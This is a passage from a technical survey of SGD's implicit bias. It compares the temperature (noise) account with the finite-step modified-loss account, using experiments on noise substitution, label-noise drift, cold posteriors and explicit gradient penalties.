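The noise also has a different effect in this experiment than in the image classifiers. The escape takes the network to a lower regularised training loss, and training and test errors both fall. In the 2020 comparison, small batches gave better test accuracy but a higher training loss.

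Ersoy and Wiesner reproduced the gap between training and test error that is typical of grokking, using a training set of only 25 examples. They again list a batch size of 64 for that run. Unless the batches contained repeated examples, each one would have held the whole training set, leaving no minibatch noise to cause the escape. Varying the batch size at one learning rate would test the escape law better, because it would change the noise without changing the length of the steps.

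## Experiments that change the kind of noise

If only the strength of the noise mattered, training with any other noise of equal strength would generalise as well as SGD does. Researchers can test this by adding artificial noise to the full-batch gradient at every step. The result depends on which property of the noise they change.

### Equal noise in every direction

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained a network with 11,330 weights on 1,200 Fashion-MNIST images, 200 of which had random labels. Full-batch gradient descent reached 100% training accuracy within 3,000 steps. From that point they continued training with a learning rate of 0.07 and different kinds of noise. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the noise had the same total variance as SGD noise with batches of 20.

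| Noise | Left the sharp minimum? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Equal in all directions, strength tuned | No |
| Equal in all directions | No |
| Independent for each weight, with SGD's variance for that weight | No |
| Along the 20 leading directions of the gradient covariance | Yes |
| Along the 20 steepest directions of the loss | Yes |
| Along the single steepest direction | Yes |
| SGD's own | Yes |

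The runs that left the minimum ended in flatter regions and did better on the test set. The fourth row is the most informative, because that noise matches the variance of SGD's noise in each weight and discards only the correlations between weights. SGD also beat the first four kinds of noise with VGG11 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, although the researchers had chosen the learning rate to suit noiseless gradient descent.

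Their explanation starts at the bottom of a bowl with Hessian $H$. Over a short time $t$, the SDE model raises the average loss by

$$\frac{T\,t}{2}\operatorname{Tr}(H\Sigma).$$

Suppose one of 10,000 directions has curvature 100, the others are flat, and the noise has a total variance of 1. The trace is 100 if all the noise lies along the steep direction and 0.01 if it is spread evenly across all directions. Real networks are less extreme, but in the Fashion-MNIST network the 140th largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was about 1% of the largest.

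This formula describes how fast the loss rises at first, which is not the same as escaping. If every direction has some curvature, the average excess loss eventually levels off at $\tfrac{T}{4}\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma$, whatever the direction of the noise. In *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2019), two of whom had worked on the earlier paper, also doubt that escape happens in practice, since loss and accuracy do not jump noticeably once a normal training run has reached a minimum.

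The experiment also provides little evidence about a Langevin diffusion in equilibrium. The tuned noise had a standard deviation of 0.001, giving a noise strength of $\tau=0.07\times0.001^2=7\times10^{-8}$. That is about 24,000 times below $2/N$, the temperature of the Bayesian posterior for 1,200 examples. Even the strongest noise in the search, at $\tau=0.0007$, was less than half of $2/N$. The experiment does show that equal noise is a poor substitute for SGD's noise at the same total strength and over a run of ordinary length.

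### Gaussian noise with the right covariance

A minibatch gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of all $N$ examples, with weight $1/B$ for the examples in the batch and zero for the rest. Wu and colleagues replaced these weights with other random numbers that had the same mean and the same or nearly the same covariance. The new noise is still a combination of single-example gradients, so it keeps its directions while its distribution changes. Producing it takes little extra compute, because one can multiply each example's loss by its random number and then compute a single gradient of the sum.

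They tried three kinds of independent random numbers for the training examples, which were Gaussian numbers, coin flips that include or exclude each example, and Gaussian numbers for a small random subset of examples. All three matched SGD's test accuracy with a small convolutional network on 1,000 Fashion-MNIST images and with VGG11 on 25,000 SVHN images. The Gaussian and coin-flip versions also matched it with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Independent random numbers for each training example therefore work well, although independent noise for each network weight had failed in the earlier experiments. Adding per-example noise to large-batch runs of the ResNet-18 restored the accuracy of small-batch SGD, but they tuned the strength of the noise for the best result.

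This is expected for a quadratic loss, because the gradient is linear in the weights. The expected loss then depends only on the mean and covariance of the final weights, which depend only on the mean and covariance of the noise. The loss of a deep network is not quadratic, so the same result is not guaranteed there.

Li and colleagues point out that the earlier runs used momentum and batch normalisation, which keep the two covariances from matching exactly. They repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with group normalisation, which computes its statistics separately for each image, and without data augmentation:

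| Run | $\epsilon$ | $B$ | SGD | Matching Gaussian noise | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 0.8 | 125 | 89.4% | 89.3% | 75.5% |
| PreResNet-32 | 0.8 | 125 | 86.9% | 86.8% | 76.5% |
| PreResNet-32 | 3.2 | 500 | 82.3% | 82.5% | not run |
| VGG16 | 0.8 | 125 | 86.8% | 86.5% | 80.9% |

The difference between SGD and Gaussian noise is never more than 0.3 points. The two PreResNet-32 runs share a temperature of 0.0064 and lower the learning rate after the same 80 epochs, yet the larger batch loses more than four points with either kind of noise. Gaussian noise therefore reproduces SGD's failures at large steps as well as its successes. The noise is still added once per full step of length $\epsilon$, so the comparison tests the distribution of the noise but not the role of step length.

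The last column overstates the effect of noise. The noiseless run in the main comparison had a sudden drop in accuracy, which Li and colleagues attribute to an interaction between normalisation and weight decay. With normalisation, gradients are perpendicular to the weights, so noisy steps lengthen the weight vector, while weight decay shortens it. Without noise, the weights can shrink until the same learning rate produces very large steps relative to their size. Part of the 14-point gap therefore comes from instability that a different learning rate or weight decay might have avoided.

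Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Gradient and Langevin Processes*, added noise to SGD without changing the step size $\epsilon$ or the batch size $B$. They drew two extra minibatches, subtracted one gradient from the other and added a multiple of the difference to the update. The difference averages to zero and its covariance is proportional to $\Sigma$, so adding it raises the effective temperature.

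The first runs trained a small convolutional network and VGG19 on CIFAR-10 for 2,000 epochs without batch normalisation, using batches of 32 to 512 and eight learning rates from 0.001 to 0.128, each held constant. Test accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of $\epsilon/B$, the ratio of learning rate to batch size, and neither the learning rate nor the batch size had a clear effect of its own. Adding enough noise to some of the coldest runs to multiply their temperature by eight improved accuracy, and the new results lay close to the same line. This is some of the best evidence that noise itself helps, because a longer step along the full-batch gradient can't explain the improvement.

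Their theory gives weaker support. They prove that, at a fixed noise covariance, the weights approach the SDE model as the step size shrinks, whatever the noise distribution. But the error bound falls only as the eighth root of the step size, so reducing the bound tenfold requires a step size $10^8$ times smaller.

### The dispute about heavy tails

The SDE model assumes that gradient noise has finite variance. Simsekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban argued in 2019 that the variance may be infinite, and that a Lévy process describes SGD better. Unlike Brownian motion, such a process makes occasional long jumps, so it can leave a minimum in a single jump instead of climbing out gradually.

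Heavy tails would change the meaning of the temperature without removing the ratio $\epsilon/B$. Suppose the noise follows a stable distribution with tail index $a$ between 1 and 2, where 2 is the Gaussian case. The sum of $n$ independent draws then grows as $n^{1/a}$. Averaging over a batch multiplies the noise by $B^{1/a-1}$, and one unit of SDE time contains $1/\epsilon$ steps, so the total noise per unit of time scales as

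$$\epsilon\cdot B^{1/a-1}\cdot\epsilon^{-1/a}=\Big(\frac{\epsilon}{B}\Big)^{1-1/a}.$$

Runs with equal $\epsilon/B$ would still receive equal noise, so the success of the linear scaling rule is not evidence for one model over the other. Li and colleagues make the same general point with an example in which the rule holds at every batch size even though the noise is never close to Gaussian.

Several groups have disputed the evidence for heavy tails. Wu and colleagues argue that the variance must be finite, because a minibatch samples from a finite set of gradients and training stays in a region where these are bounded. This argument rules out infinite variance, but not rare gradients large enough to matter over a training run. Panigrahi and colleagues tested the noise directly and reported in 2019 that it was close to Gaussian early in training for batches above 256, but not in general. Li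 and colleagues prove that the method used in 2019 to measure heavy tails can classify Gaussian noise as non-Gaussian.

The substitution experiments are better evidence about test accuracy than the shape of the tails is. Gaussian noise, which has no heavy tails, did as well as SGD's noise in every comparison above, so these image classifiers didn't need long jumps. Heavy tails may even do harm elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which SGD did much better after large gradients were clipped.

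### How noise moves the weights along a valley

The Gibbs argument needs a long-run distribution over separate minima. Large networks, however, tend to have connected valleys in which every point fits the training data equally well, and noise can push the weights along such a valley in a consistent direction. Let $v$ be the position along the valley and $u$ the distance from its floor, so that

$$C=\tfrac12\,\lambda(v)\,u^2 .$$

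Suppose that the noise acts only across the valley, with variance $\sigma^2$ per example. The push then arises as follows:

1. The noise keeps $u$ away from zero. As in any bowl, its variance is $T\sigma^2/(2\lambda)$.
2. Away from the floor, the loss also has a slope along the valley, $\tfrac12\lambda'(v)\,u^2$. It has the same sign on both sides of the floor, so it does not average out.
3. The average force along the valley is therefore $-\tfrac{T\sigma^2}{4}\,\lambda'(v)/\lambda(v)$, which moves the weights to where the valley is wider.

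Label noise is the clearest case. If each label receives a fresh random error of variance $s^2$ each time it is used, and the loss is half the squared error, then $\Sigma=s^2H$ at a perfect fit. So $\sigma^2=s^2\lambda(v)$, and the force becomes $-\tfrac{Ts^2}{4}\lambda'(v)$. The weights therefore move toward lower curvature at a speed proportional to $T$. Because no noise acts along the valley, they can come to rest at its flattest point.

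The earlier two-weight network, with its valley $w_1w_2=1$, allows an exact check. For any residual $r$, one SGD step gives

$$w_1^2-w_2^2\;\longrightarrow\;(1-\epsilon^2r^2)\,(w_1^2-w_2^2).$$

Gradient flow would leave this difference unchanged, whereas label noise shrinks it at a rate of $Ts^2$ per unit of SDE time, until $w_1=w_2=1$. With $\epsilon=0.01$, $B=1$ and $s=0.5$, a run that starts at $(2,\,0.5)$ behaves like this:

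| SDE time | Steps | $w_1^2-w_2^2$ | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| 400 | 40,000 | 1.38 | 2.43 |
| 800 | 80,000 | 0.51 | 2.06 |

At a quarter of the temperature, the run would take four times as long to reach the same place. Temperature matters here because training time is limited, and no Gibbs distribution is involved. A strict Langevin diffusion also drifts towards wide parts of the valley, but it moves randomly along the valley as well. The drift and the variance of the random motion are both proportional to $\tau$, so raising the temperature speeds up the movement without biasing it more strongly towards flat regions.

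*Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019) describes this mechanism for SGD with label noise once training error has reached zero. The weights jitter within a radius proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$ in steep directions, and the regularising drift acts in the remaining directions. The drift lowers the average squared gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. In the two-weight example, this quantity is $w_1^2+w_2^2$, which is the curvature. *Doubly Stochastic Models* (2023) derives a penalty of the same form without assuming anything about the network's structure.

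Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) and Li, Wang and Arora (2022) proved more general theorems about label noise and movement along a valley. The movement takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ steps because its speed per unit of SDE time is proportional to $\epsilon$. The weak-approximation theorem covers only about $1/\epsilon$ steps, which is why its error bound looks the same with and without noise.

### Noise that vanishes at a perfect fit

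Ordinary training adds no errors to the labels, so minibatch noise vanishes as the network approaches a perfect fit, and the drift vanishes with it. Noise earlier in training can still determine where the weights end up. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, analysed this effect for a model that predicts $\sum_k\beta_kx_k$ and writes each coefficient as $\beta_k=w_{+,k}^2-w_{-,k}^2$. Many settings of the coefficients fit the data exactly, and training selects one of them.

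All weights start at $\alpha$. When the residual on the current example is $r$, an SGD step multiplies $w_{+,k}$ by $1-\epsilon rx_k$ and $w_{-,k}$ by $1+\epsilon rx_k$. The product of the two weights therefore shrinks by a factor of $1-\epsilon^2r^2x_k^2$, whatever the sign of the residual. Under gradient flow it would keep its initial value of $\alpha^2$. The final solution is the one that gradient flow would have reached from a smaller starting value,

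$$\alpha_{\infty,k}=\alpha\,\exp\!\Big(-2\,\epsilon\,m_k\int_0^\infty C\,dt\Big),$$

where $m_k$ is the average of $x_k^2$ and $C$ is a quarter of the mean squared error. If $\alpha=0.1$, $m_k=1$ and $\epsilon$ times the integral is 1, the effective starting value is 0.014. In this model small starting values lead to sparse solutions, in which most coefficients are close to zero, while large ones lead to solutions that spread the prediction over many coefficients. For larger batches an effective step size replaces $\epsilon$.

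The integral means that the bias depends on how long the noise acts as well as how strong it is. Noise acts for as long as errors remain, so slower convergence gives a stronger bias. Pesme and colleagues tested SGD on a regression with 40 examples and 100 coefficients, only five of which were non-zero. It found better solutions than gradient descent from every starting value they show. Of two SGD runs that differed only in their random draws, the one with the larger integral did better on validation data.

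The benefit depends on the true solution being sparse, and Pesme and colleagues expect it to disappear when $\alpha$ is very large. Their proof is for an SDE with a simplified noise covariance and a sufficiently small step size. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) weakens the objection about step size. It proves that, as the number of dimensions grows, an SDE with position-dependent noise tracks the loss and average curvature of SGD at fixed step sizes, even ones too large for training to converge. But the theorem assumes Gaussian data and a fresh example at every step, so it does not cover repeated passes through one training set.

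*Shape Matters* (2020) studies a similar model with squared weights and label noise. According to Pesme and colleagues, the noise biases the solution towards the origin. The noise on each weight is proportional to the weight. A rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the original value, so weights that the data do not constrain decay towards zero. Additive noise of constant strength does not have this effect.

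Noise that varies with position can also override differences in loss. Cheng and colleagues construct a one-dimensional loss with a shallow minimum and a much deeper one, and make the noise six times as large at the deeper one. In the long-run density that they derive, the peak at the deeper minimum has vanished. (Their formula corresponds to noise $\sqrt2$ times as strong as they state. At the stated strength a lower second peak survives, but the deeper minimum still loses nearly all of its advantage.)

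### Langevin samplers and cold posteriors

Bayesian samplers add enough artificial noise to make the weights follow a Gibbs distribution, then average the predictions of many samples. In their usual convention, a temperature of 1 gives the posterior and corresponds to $\tau=2/N$ here.

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) ran samplers at different temperatures for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a recurrent network on film reviews. At a temperature of 1 the samplers predicted worse than ordinary SGD, and they did better at temperatures far below 1. This "cold posterior" effect is a problem for the Bayesian version of the temperature argument, in which the natural temperature of 1 should work well.

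Later work looked for the cause of the cold posterior effect in the statistical model rather than in the dynamics. Aitchison proposed that curated datasets contain only images whose labels several people agreed on, so each label carries more information than the standard likelihood assumes, and a lower temperature compensates for that. Izmailov and colleagues (2021) sampled with full-batch gradients, which took a great deal of computation, and saw little sign of the effect once they removed data augmentation. Augmentation makes it unclear how many independent examples the likelihood should count. If these explanations are right, the standard posterior temperature is not far wrong for a correctly specified model, but the best temperature depends on details that $\epsilon/B$ does not include.

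In *Controlled Langevin dynamics for sampling of feedforward neural networks trained with minibatches*, Zambon, Caruso and colleagues (2026) report that a thermal sampler can do about as well as standard training. Their method uses minibatch gradients but keeps minibatch noise a small part of the total and adds the rest as independent noise. They trained a network with about one million weights on five million artificial examples in ten classes, about a tenth of which look more like another class than their own.

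In their units, the posterior temperature is one divided by the number of training examples, or $2\times10^{-7}$. At half that temperature the network overfitted, with a training error of 1.4% and a test error of 17%. Just above $2\times10^{-7}$, the test error dropped abruptly to about 11.3%, and it stayed near that level up to $10^{-6}$. The best temperatures in this experiment were therefore between roughly one and five times the posterior temperature, which is the opposite of a cold posterior.

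The paper describes the result as comparable to SGD, but the baseline was Adam with early stopping, which reached 11.2%. On MNIST, the sampler nearly matched Adam on a fully connected network (1.89% error against 1.87%) but did worse on a convolutional one (0.82% against 0.62%). Those figures are the lowest test errors reached during each run, so they don't show that the sampler keeps its error that low without early stopping. The artificial task also had five examples per weight, whereas the puzzle about small batches mostly concerns networks with more weights than examples.

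### A heat bath or a scale factor

These experiments make it hard to regard SGD as a particle in a heat bath. Noise from a heat bath is equally strong in every direction, and Zhu and colleagues could not reproduce SGD's results with noise of that kind. Training with deliberately added thermal noise can generalise well, but that result applies to samplers, which add a kind of noise that minibatches do not.

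The more modest reading is that $T$ scales a covariance that the network and the data determine. This fits the experiments that substituted Gaussian noise, those in which Cheng and colleagues added noise, and the drift along valleys, where a higher $T$ moves the weights further in the same time. It also allows for a separate effect of step length, since almost all of these experiments used steps of ordinary length.

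## The bias that comes from steps of finite size

The rival explanation, from 2021, is that the benefit comes from the length of the steps. It relies on backward error analysis, a method from numerical analysis for finding what a step-by-step calculation actually computes.

### The flow that gradient descent follows

Solving a differential equation in finite steps gives a result that differs slightly from the exact solution. Analysts usually measure that difference, but backward error analysis looks for a slightly different equation whose exact solution passes through the computed points. Any systematic effect of the step length appears as an extra term in that equation.

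For a single weight with $C=\tfrac12\lambda\omega^2$, one can find the equation exactly. A step of gradient descent multiplies the weight by $1-\epsilon\lambda$, and a smooth flow $d\omega/dt=-\kappa\omega$ multiplies it by $e^{-\kappa\epsilon}$ in the same time. The two agree if

$$\kappa=-\frac{\ln(1-\epsilon\lambda)}{\epsilon}=\lambda+\frac{\epsilon\lambda^2}{2}+\frac{\epsilon^2\lambda^3}{3}+\dots$$

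Gradient descent therefore moves as a smooth flow would in a slightly steeper bowl. Keeping only the first correction amounts to adding $\tfrac{\epsilon}{4}\lambda^2\omega^2$ to the loss, which is $\tfrac{\epsilon}{4}$ times the squared slope. The table gives the factor that multiplies the weight in one step when $\lambda=10$:

| Learning rate $\epsilon$ | Gradient descent | Gradient flow | Flow with the first correction |
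|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.900 |
| 0.05 | 0.500 | 0.607 | 0.535 |
| 0.15 | −0.500 | 0.223 | 0.072 |

In the last row, $\epsilon\lambda$ exceeds 1, so the logarithm is undefined. Here gradient descent jumps over the minimum, which no smooth flow along a line can do.

With many weights, the first correction is the one already derived for the drift of the second-order SDE. Without its noise term, that equation is gradient flow on

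$$\widetilde C_{\text{GD}}(\omega)=C(\omega)+\frac{\epsilon}{4}\lVert\nabla C(\omega)\rVert^2 .$$

Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, derived this modified loss, which is the original loss plus an added term, for full-batch gradient descent. They interpreted the added term as an implicit regulariser, a penalty that training effectively minimises although it isn't part of the original loss. Using the modified loss reduces the error of a single step from order $\epsilon^2$ to order $\epsilon^3$.

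This penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it affects the path of training more than the set of points where training can end. In the two-weight network with loss $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$, gradient flow from $(3,1)$ keeps $w_1^2-w_2^2$ at 8 and ends at a minimum with curvature 8.25. Each step of gradient descent multiplies that difference by $1-\epsilon^2r^2$, the same factor as in the label-noise example. With $\epsilon=0.1$, nearly all of the change comes from the first step, when $r=2$, and the run ends at a slightly flatter minimum, with curvature 7.94, even though there is no noise.

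Barrett and Dherin stress that the penalty does not help gradient descent escape a local minimum, because a local minimum of $C$ is also a local minimum of the modified loss. The penalty's effect does not involve the barrier crossings of the Langevin picture.

### One shuffled epoch

In 2021, Smith and colleagues extended the method to SGD as most people run it, with the data shuffled once per epoch and split into minibatches that don't overlap. Let $m=N/B$ be the number of minibatches (earlier, $m$ was the momentum), and let $C_k$ be the average loss on minibatch $k$. The full-batch loss $C$ is then the average of the $C_k$. Expanding one epoch around its starting point gives

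$$\omega_m=\omega_0-\epsilon\sum_{k}\nabla C_k+\epsilon^2\sum_{k<j}\nabla^2C_j\,\nabla C_k+\text{terms of order }m^3\epsilon^3 .$$

The double sum is there because each minibatch $j$ acts on weights that the earlier minibatches $k$ have already moved.

The first sum equals $m\nabla C$ whatever the sequence of minibatches. To first order in $\epsilon$, an epoch of shuffled SGD is therefore one long step of full-batch gradient descent, with no noise. Randomness enters only at order $\epsilon^2$, where the sequence matters.

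To find the average effect, pair every order with its reverse. Each pair of different minibatches then appears once in either order, and the average of the double sum is

$$\frac12\sum_{j\neq k}\nabla^2C_j\,\nabla C_k=\frac{m^2}{2}\,\nabla^2C\,\nabla C-\frac12\sum_k\nabla^2C_k\,\nabla C_k .$$

Gradient flow on $C$ for a time $m\epsilon$ also produces the term with $m^2$. What remains is the last sum, which matches the flow on a modified loss:

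$$\widetilde C_{\text{SGD}}(\omega)=C(\omega)+\frac{\epsilon}{4m}\sum_{k}\lVert\nabla C_k(\omega)\rVert^2 .$$

The penalty arises because a shuffled epoch uses each minibatch only once, so a minibatch's own update never affects its gradient within that epoch. In a smooth flow, each minibatch's gradient changes as the parameters move along its own gradient as well as those of the other minibatches.

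This penalty can move the minimum, unlike the penalty for full-batch gradient descent. At a minimum of $C$, the minibatch gradients sum to zero, but each one need not be zero. $C$ and the penalised loss have the same global minima only if the network can fit every training example perfectly.

### Two minibatches and one weight

A small example makes it possible to check the formula exactly. Take two minibatches of one example each, with losses $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ and $\tfrac32(w+1)^2$. Their gradients are $w-1$ and $3(w+1)$, and the average gradient is $2w+1$, so the plain minimum is $w=-0.5$. The gradient of the penalty is $\tfrac{\epsilon}{4}(10w+8)$, and setting the total to zero gives

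$$w=-\frac{1+2\epsilon}{2+2.5\,\epsilon},$$

which is about $-0.533$ at $\epsilon=0.1$.

When SGD itself runs at $\epsilon=0.1$, a step on the $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ batch turns $w$ into $0.9w+0.1$, and a step on the $\tfrac32(w+1)^2$ batch turns it into $0.7w-0.3$. An epoch gives $0.63w-0.23$ in one order and $0.63w-0.17$ in the other. The average of the two is $0.63w-0.20$, so the mean weight settles at $-0.20/0.37\approx-0.541$. For general $\epsilon$, it settles at $-2/(4-3\epsilon)$.

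| Learning rate $\epsilon$ | Minimum of $C$ | Minimum of the modified loss | Exact mean of shuffled SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.5 | −0.5037 | −0.5038 |
| 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.533 | −0.541 |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.582 | −0.645 |

The modified loss explains most of the shift at $\epsilon=0.1$ but only a little over half of it at $\epsilon=0.3$.

The example also shows the missing noise. With $\epsilon=0.1$, one shuffled epoch moves the weight from $-0.5$ to either $-0.545$ or $-0.485$. Two independent draws can pick the same batch twice, which moves the weight to $-0.755$ or $-0.215$ instead.

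### The same prediction as temperature

The squared minibatch gradients contain two different quantities, which become visible after averaging over all ways of dividing the data into minibatches. With the gradient covariance $\Sigma$ as before,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\widetilde C_{\text{SGD}}=C+\frac{\epsilon}{4}\lVert\nabla C\rVert^2+\frac{\epsilon}{4}\Big(\frac1B-\frac1N\Big)\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma .$$

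The full-gradient part, $\tfrac{\epsilon}{4}\lVert\nabla C\rVert^2$, is Barrett and Dherin's penalty and depends on the learning rate alone. The variance part penalises disagreement between the gradients of single examples, and for $N\gg B$ it is $\tfrac{T}{4}\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma$. In the example above, the two parts are $\tfrac{\epsilon}{4}(2w+1)^2$ and $\tfrac{\epsilon}{4}(w+2)^2$. The full-gradient part is zero at the plain minimum, so it doesn't shift it. The variance part pulls the weight towards $-2$, where the two gradients agree.

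The relative size of the two parts depends on the batch size. Suppose $\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma$ is 1,000 times $\lVert\nabla C\rVert^2$. At $B=32$, the variance part is about 31 times the full-gradient part, so the bias depends almost entirely on $\epsilon/B$. The two parts are equal at $B=1{,}000$, and at much larger batch sizes the bias depends on $\epsilon$ alone.

So the finite-step theory also predicts that the linear scaling rule holds for small batches and fails for large ones. Much of the evidence for temperature is therefore weaker than it looked, because a benefit from the variance penalty would produce the same matching learning curves and the same best $\epsilon/B$ across batch sizes. The finite-step theory is also consistent with the link between high $\epsilon/B$ and low curvature, because $\Sigma$ resembles the Hessian near a good fit, so a stronger penalty on $\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma$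 should leave flatter solutions. Experiments that only hold $\epsilon/B$ constant cannot decide between the two theories.

Momentum changes the relative size of the two parts. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, calculate what the memory of past gradients adds to the modified loss, again by averaging over batch orders. At a momentum of 0.9, it adds about $45\,\epsilon\lVert\nabla C\rVert^2$ and $2.4\,\tfrac{\epsilon}{B}\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma$. The numerical coefficient of the first term, which doesn't depend on batch size, is 19 times that of the second, whereas in plain SGD the two are equal. This may be one reason why equal temperatures did not always give equal accuracy in runs with momentum. For Adam, the same method yields a full-batch term and five noise terms. Cattaneo and Shigida use these terms to predict that the best settings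 for Adam's memory differ between small and large batches, and their language-model experiments agree qualitatively.

### Adding the penalty by hand

If large learning rates help because of an implicit penalty, then writing the penalty into the loss should help at small learning rates. Smith and colleagues tested this by training on

$$C(\omega)+\frac{\mu}{4m}\sum_k\lVert\nabla C_k(\omega)\rVert^2$$

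with an adjustable strength $\mu$. Differentiating the penalty makes training five to ten times as expensive, so they used a small network, a 10-1 Wide-ResNet, on CIFAR-10. They trained for 6,400 epochs with batches of 32, at a constant learning rate and without momentum or batch normalisation. For each setting they averaged the best five of seven runs and took the highest test accuracy that each run reached at any time, which makes the absolute figures optimistic.

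Without the penalty, test accuracy was highest at $\epsilon=2^{-6}$. With the learning rate fixed at $2^{-9}$, test accuracy rose as $\mu$ increased to $2^{-6}$, then fell. The best explicit penalty thus had the same strength as the implicit penalty at the best learning rate, to within the factor of two between neighbouring settings. The penalty closed the accuracy gap between the small and large learning rates, although the penalised runs had only an eighth of the temperature of the runs at the large learning rate.

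The penalty also changed which learning rate was best:

| Explicit penalty | Best $\epsilon$ for training accuracy | Best $\epsilon$ for test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2^{-10}$ | $2^{-6}$ |
| $\mu=2^{-6}$ | $2^{-8}$ | $2^{-8}$ |

Without the penalty, the best learning rate for test accuracy was 16 times the best one for training accuracy. (An appendix gives the latter as $2^{-9}$ instead of $2^{-10}$, which would make the factor eight.) With the penalty, the two coincided, so large learning rates had lost most of their special advantage. In further runs at a fixed learning rate, different batch sizes gave similar test accuracy when $\mu/B$ was the same, as they do when $\epsilon/B$ is the same.

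These results show that the penalty is a good regulariser for this network, but that alone would be weak evidence about SGD, because other regularisers can also replace some of the benefit of noise. The agreement between the best $\mu$ and the best $\epsilon$ is more specific evidence, but it did not carry over to a second experiment. On Fashion-MNIST, with a fully connected network and batches of 16, the best learning rate was $2^{-5}$ and the best penalty strength was $2^{-2}$, eight times as large. A strength of $2^{-4}$ already matched the best accuracy reached without the penalty, so the discrepancy is smaller than the factor of eight suggests. Still, stronger penalties improved accuracy further, so the explicit penalty had a benefit that a large learning rate didn't provide.

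Novack, Kaur and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD*, repeated the test with large batches. They trained a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation at batch sizes of 128 and 5,120, tuning the learning rate separately for each. They then split each large batch into micro-batches of 128 and added a penalty on the average squared gradient of the micro-batches. A variant, the Fisher penalty, uses labels drawn from the network's own predictions.

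| Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 128 | 92.3% | 71.0% | 39.6% | 93.7% |
| Batch 5,120 | 90.0% | 66.5% | 27.7% | 90.4% |
| Batch 5,120, gradient penalty | 92.0% | 70.2% | 37.8% | 92.8% |
| Batch 5,120, Fisher penalty | 91.8% | 71.2% | 40.3% | 93.7% |

The gradient penalty recovered most of the loss on all four datasets, and the Fisher penalty recovered all of it on three. Penalties on the sensitivity of the network's outputs to its weights, which do not depend on how wrong the outputs are, recovered little or nothing on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

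The size of the micro-batches mattered. With micro-batches of 2,560, the gradient penalty gave an accuracy of only 64.2% on CIFAR-100, worse than no penalty, and 32.0% on Tiny-ImageNet. Gradients vary less between larger micro-batches, so the penalty falls mostly on the full gradient, and retuning its strength cannot restore the balance between the full gradient and the variance. If the penalty explains the advantage of small batches, most of that advantage must therefore come from penalising the variance.

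The gradient penalty prevented the early surge in gradient norms that occurred in large-batch training, but later drove the norms well below those of small-batch SGD. Recovering the accuracy with a penalty therefore doesn't prove that SGD achieves it the same way.

A more direct approach is to estimate the penalty from the path of the weights. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) measure how weight updates differ from the gradient of the loss, then fit the gradient of a candidate penalty to that difference. In tests where the penalty was known, the method recovered ordinary weight penalties and the quadratic penalty that early stopping produces.

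### Why less gradient variance could mean better predictions

The modified loss explains why SGD might prefer weights at which the examples' gradients agree, but not why such weights should do better on new data. One proposed reason draws on the bootstrap, a statistical method that estimates how much a result would vary between datasets by drawing new samples from the one dataset at hand. Minibatches are such samples, and in *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Lan, Schäfer and Liu (2025) argue that the variation between minibatch gradients estimates how much the trained weights depend on the particular training set.

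They start with a thought experiment in which a fresh example replaces one of the $N$ training examples and training runs again. Let $D$ be the average over such replacements of $\delta\delta^{\top}$, where $\delta$ is the change in the final weights. Under their assumptions, the expected gap between test loss and training loss is approximately

$$\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}(H D),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian at the solution. A network generalises badly if swapping one example moves the weights a long way in steep directions. Lan and colleagues bound this quantity by two sums along the training path. One contains the gradient covariance over the whole population of possible examples, and the minibatch covariance approaches it as the training set grows. Keeping $\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma$ small during training therefore keeps that half of the bound small.

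This argument adds a link to generalisation to the modified loss of Smith and colleagues, and has the advantage of not relying on flatness alone. Lan and colleagues tested it on a two-dimensional problem, where they built training losses by averaging 30 randomly drawn functions. In the case they illustrate, the training loss had a false minimum that was deeper and wider than the good one, but the individual functions differed more from one another there. SGD still settled in the good minimum. Its average test loss over all starting points was 5.3, compared with 11 or more for full-batch gradient descent, with or without added Gaussian noise.

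The problem contains false minima of this kind by design, so it shows that the mechanism can work but not how common it is in neural networks. The theory also assumes small learning rates and a solution that hardly changes when one example changes. On Fashion-MNIST, Lan and colleagues trained a convolutional network with an explicit penalty on the squared minibatch gradient, nearly the same penalty as in the 2021 experiments. The penalty lowered the average test loss, although strong penalties became risky at higher learning rates.

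### How small the steps have to be

The derivation of the modified loss for SGD drops terms of order $m^3\epsilon^3$, so it needs $m\epsilon$ to be small. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, with about 1,560 minibatches per epoch, $m\epsilon$ was about 24 at the best learning rate. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, $m\epsilon$ was about 117. The expansion has no mathematical justification at such values. Smith and colleagues call it an "extreme approximation", but defend it on the grounds that most earlier theories neglect even the terms of order $\epsilon^2$ and that their experiments agree with the prediction.

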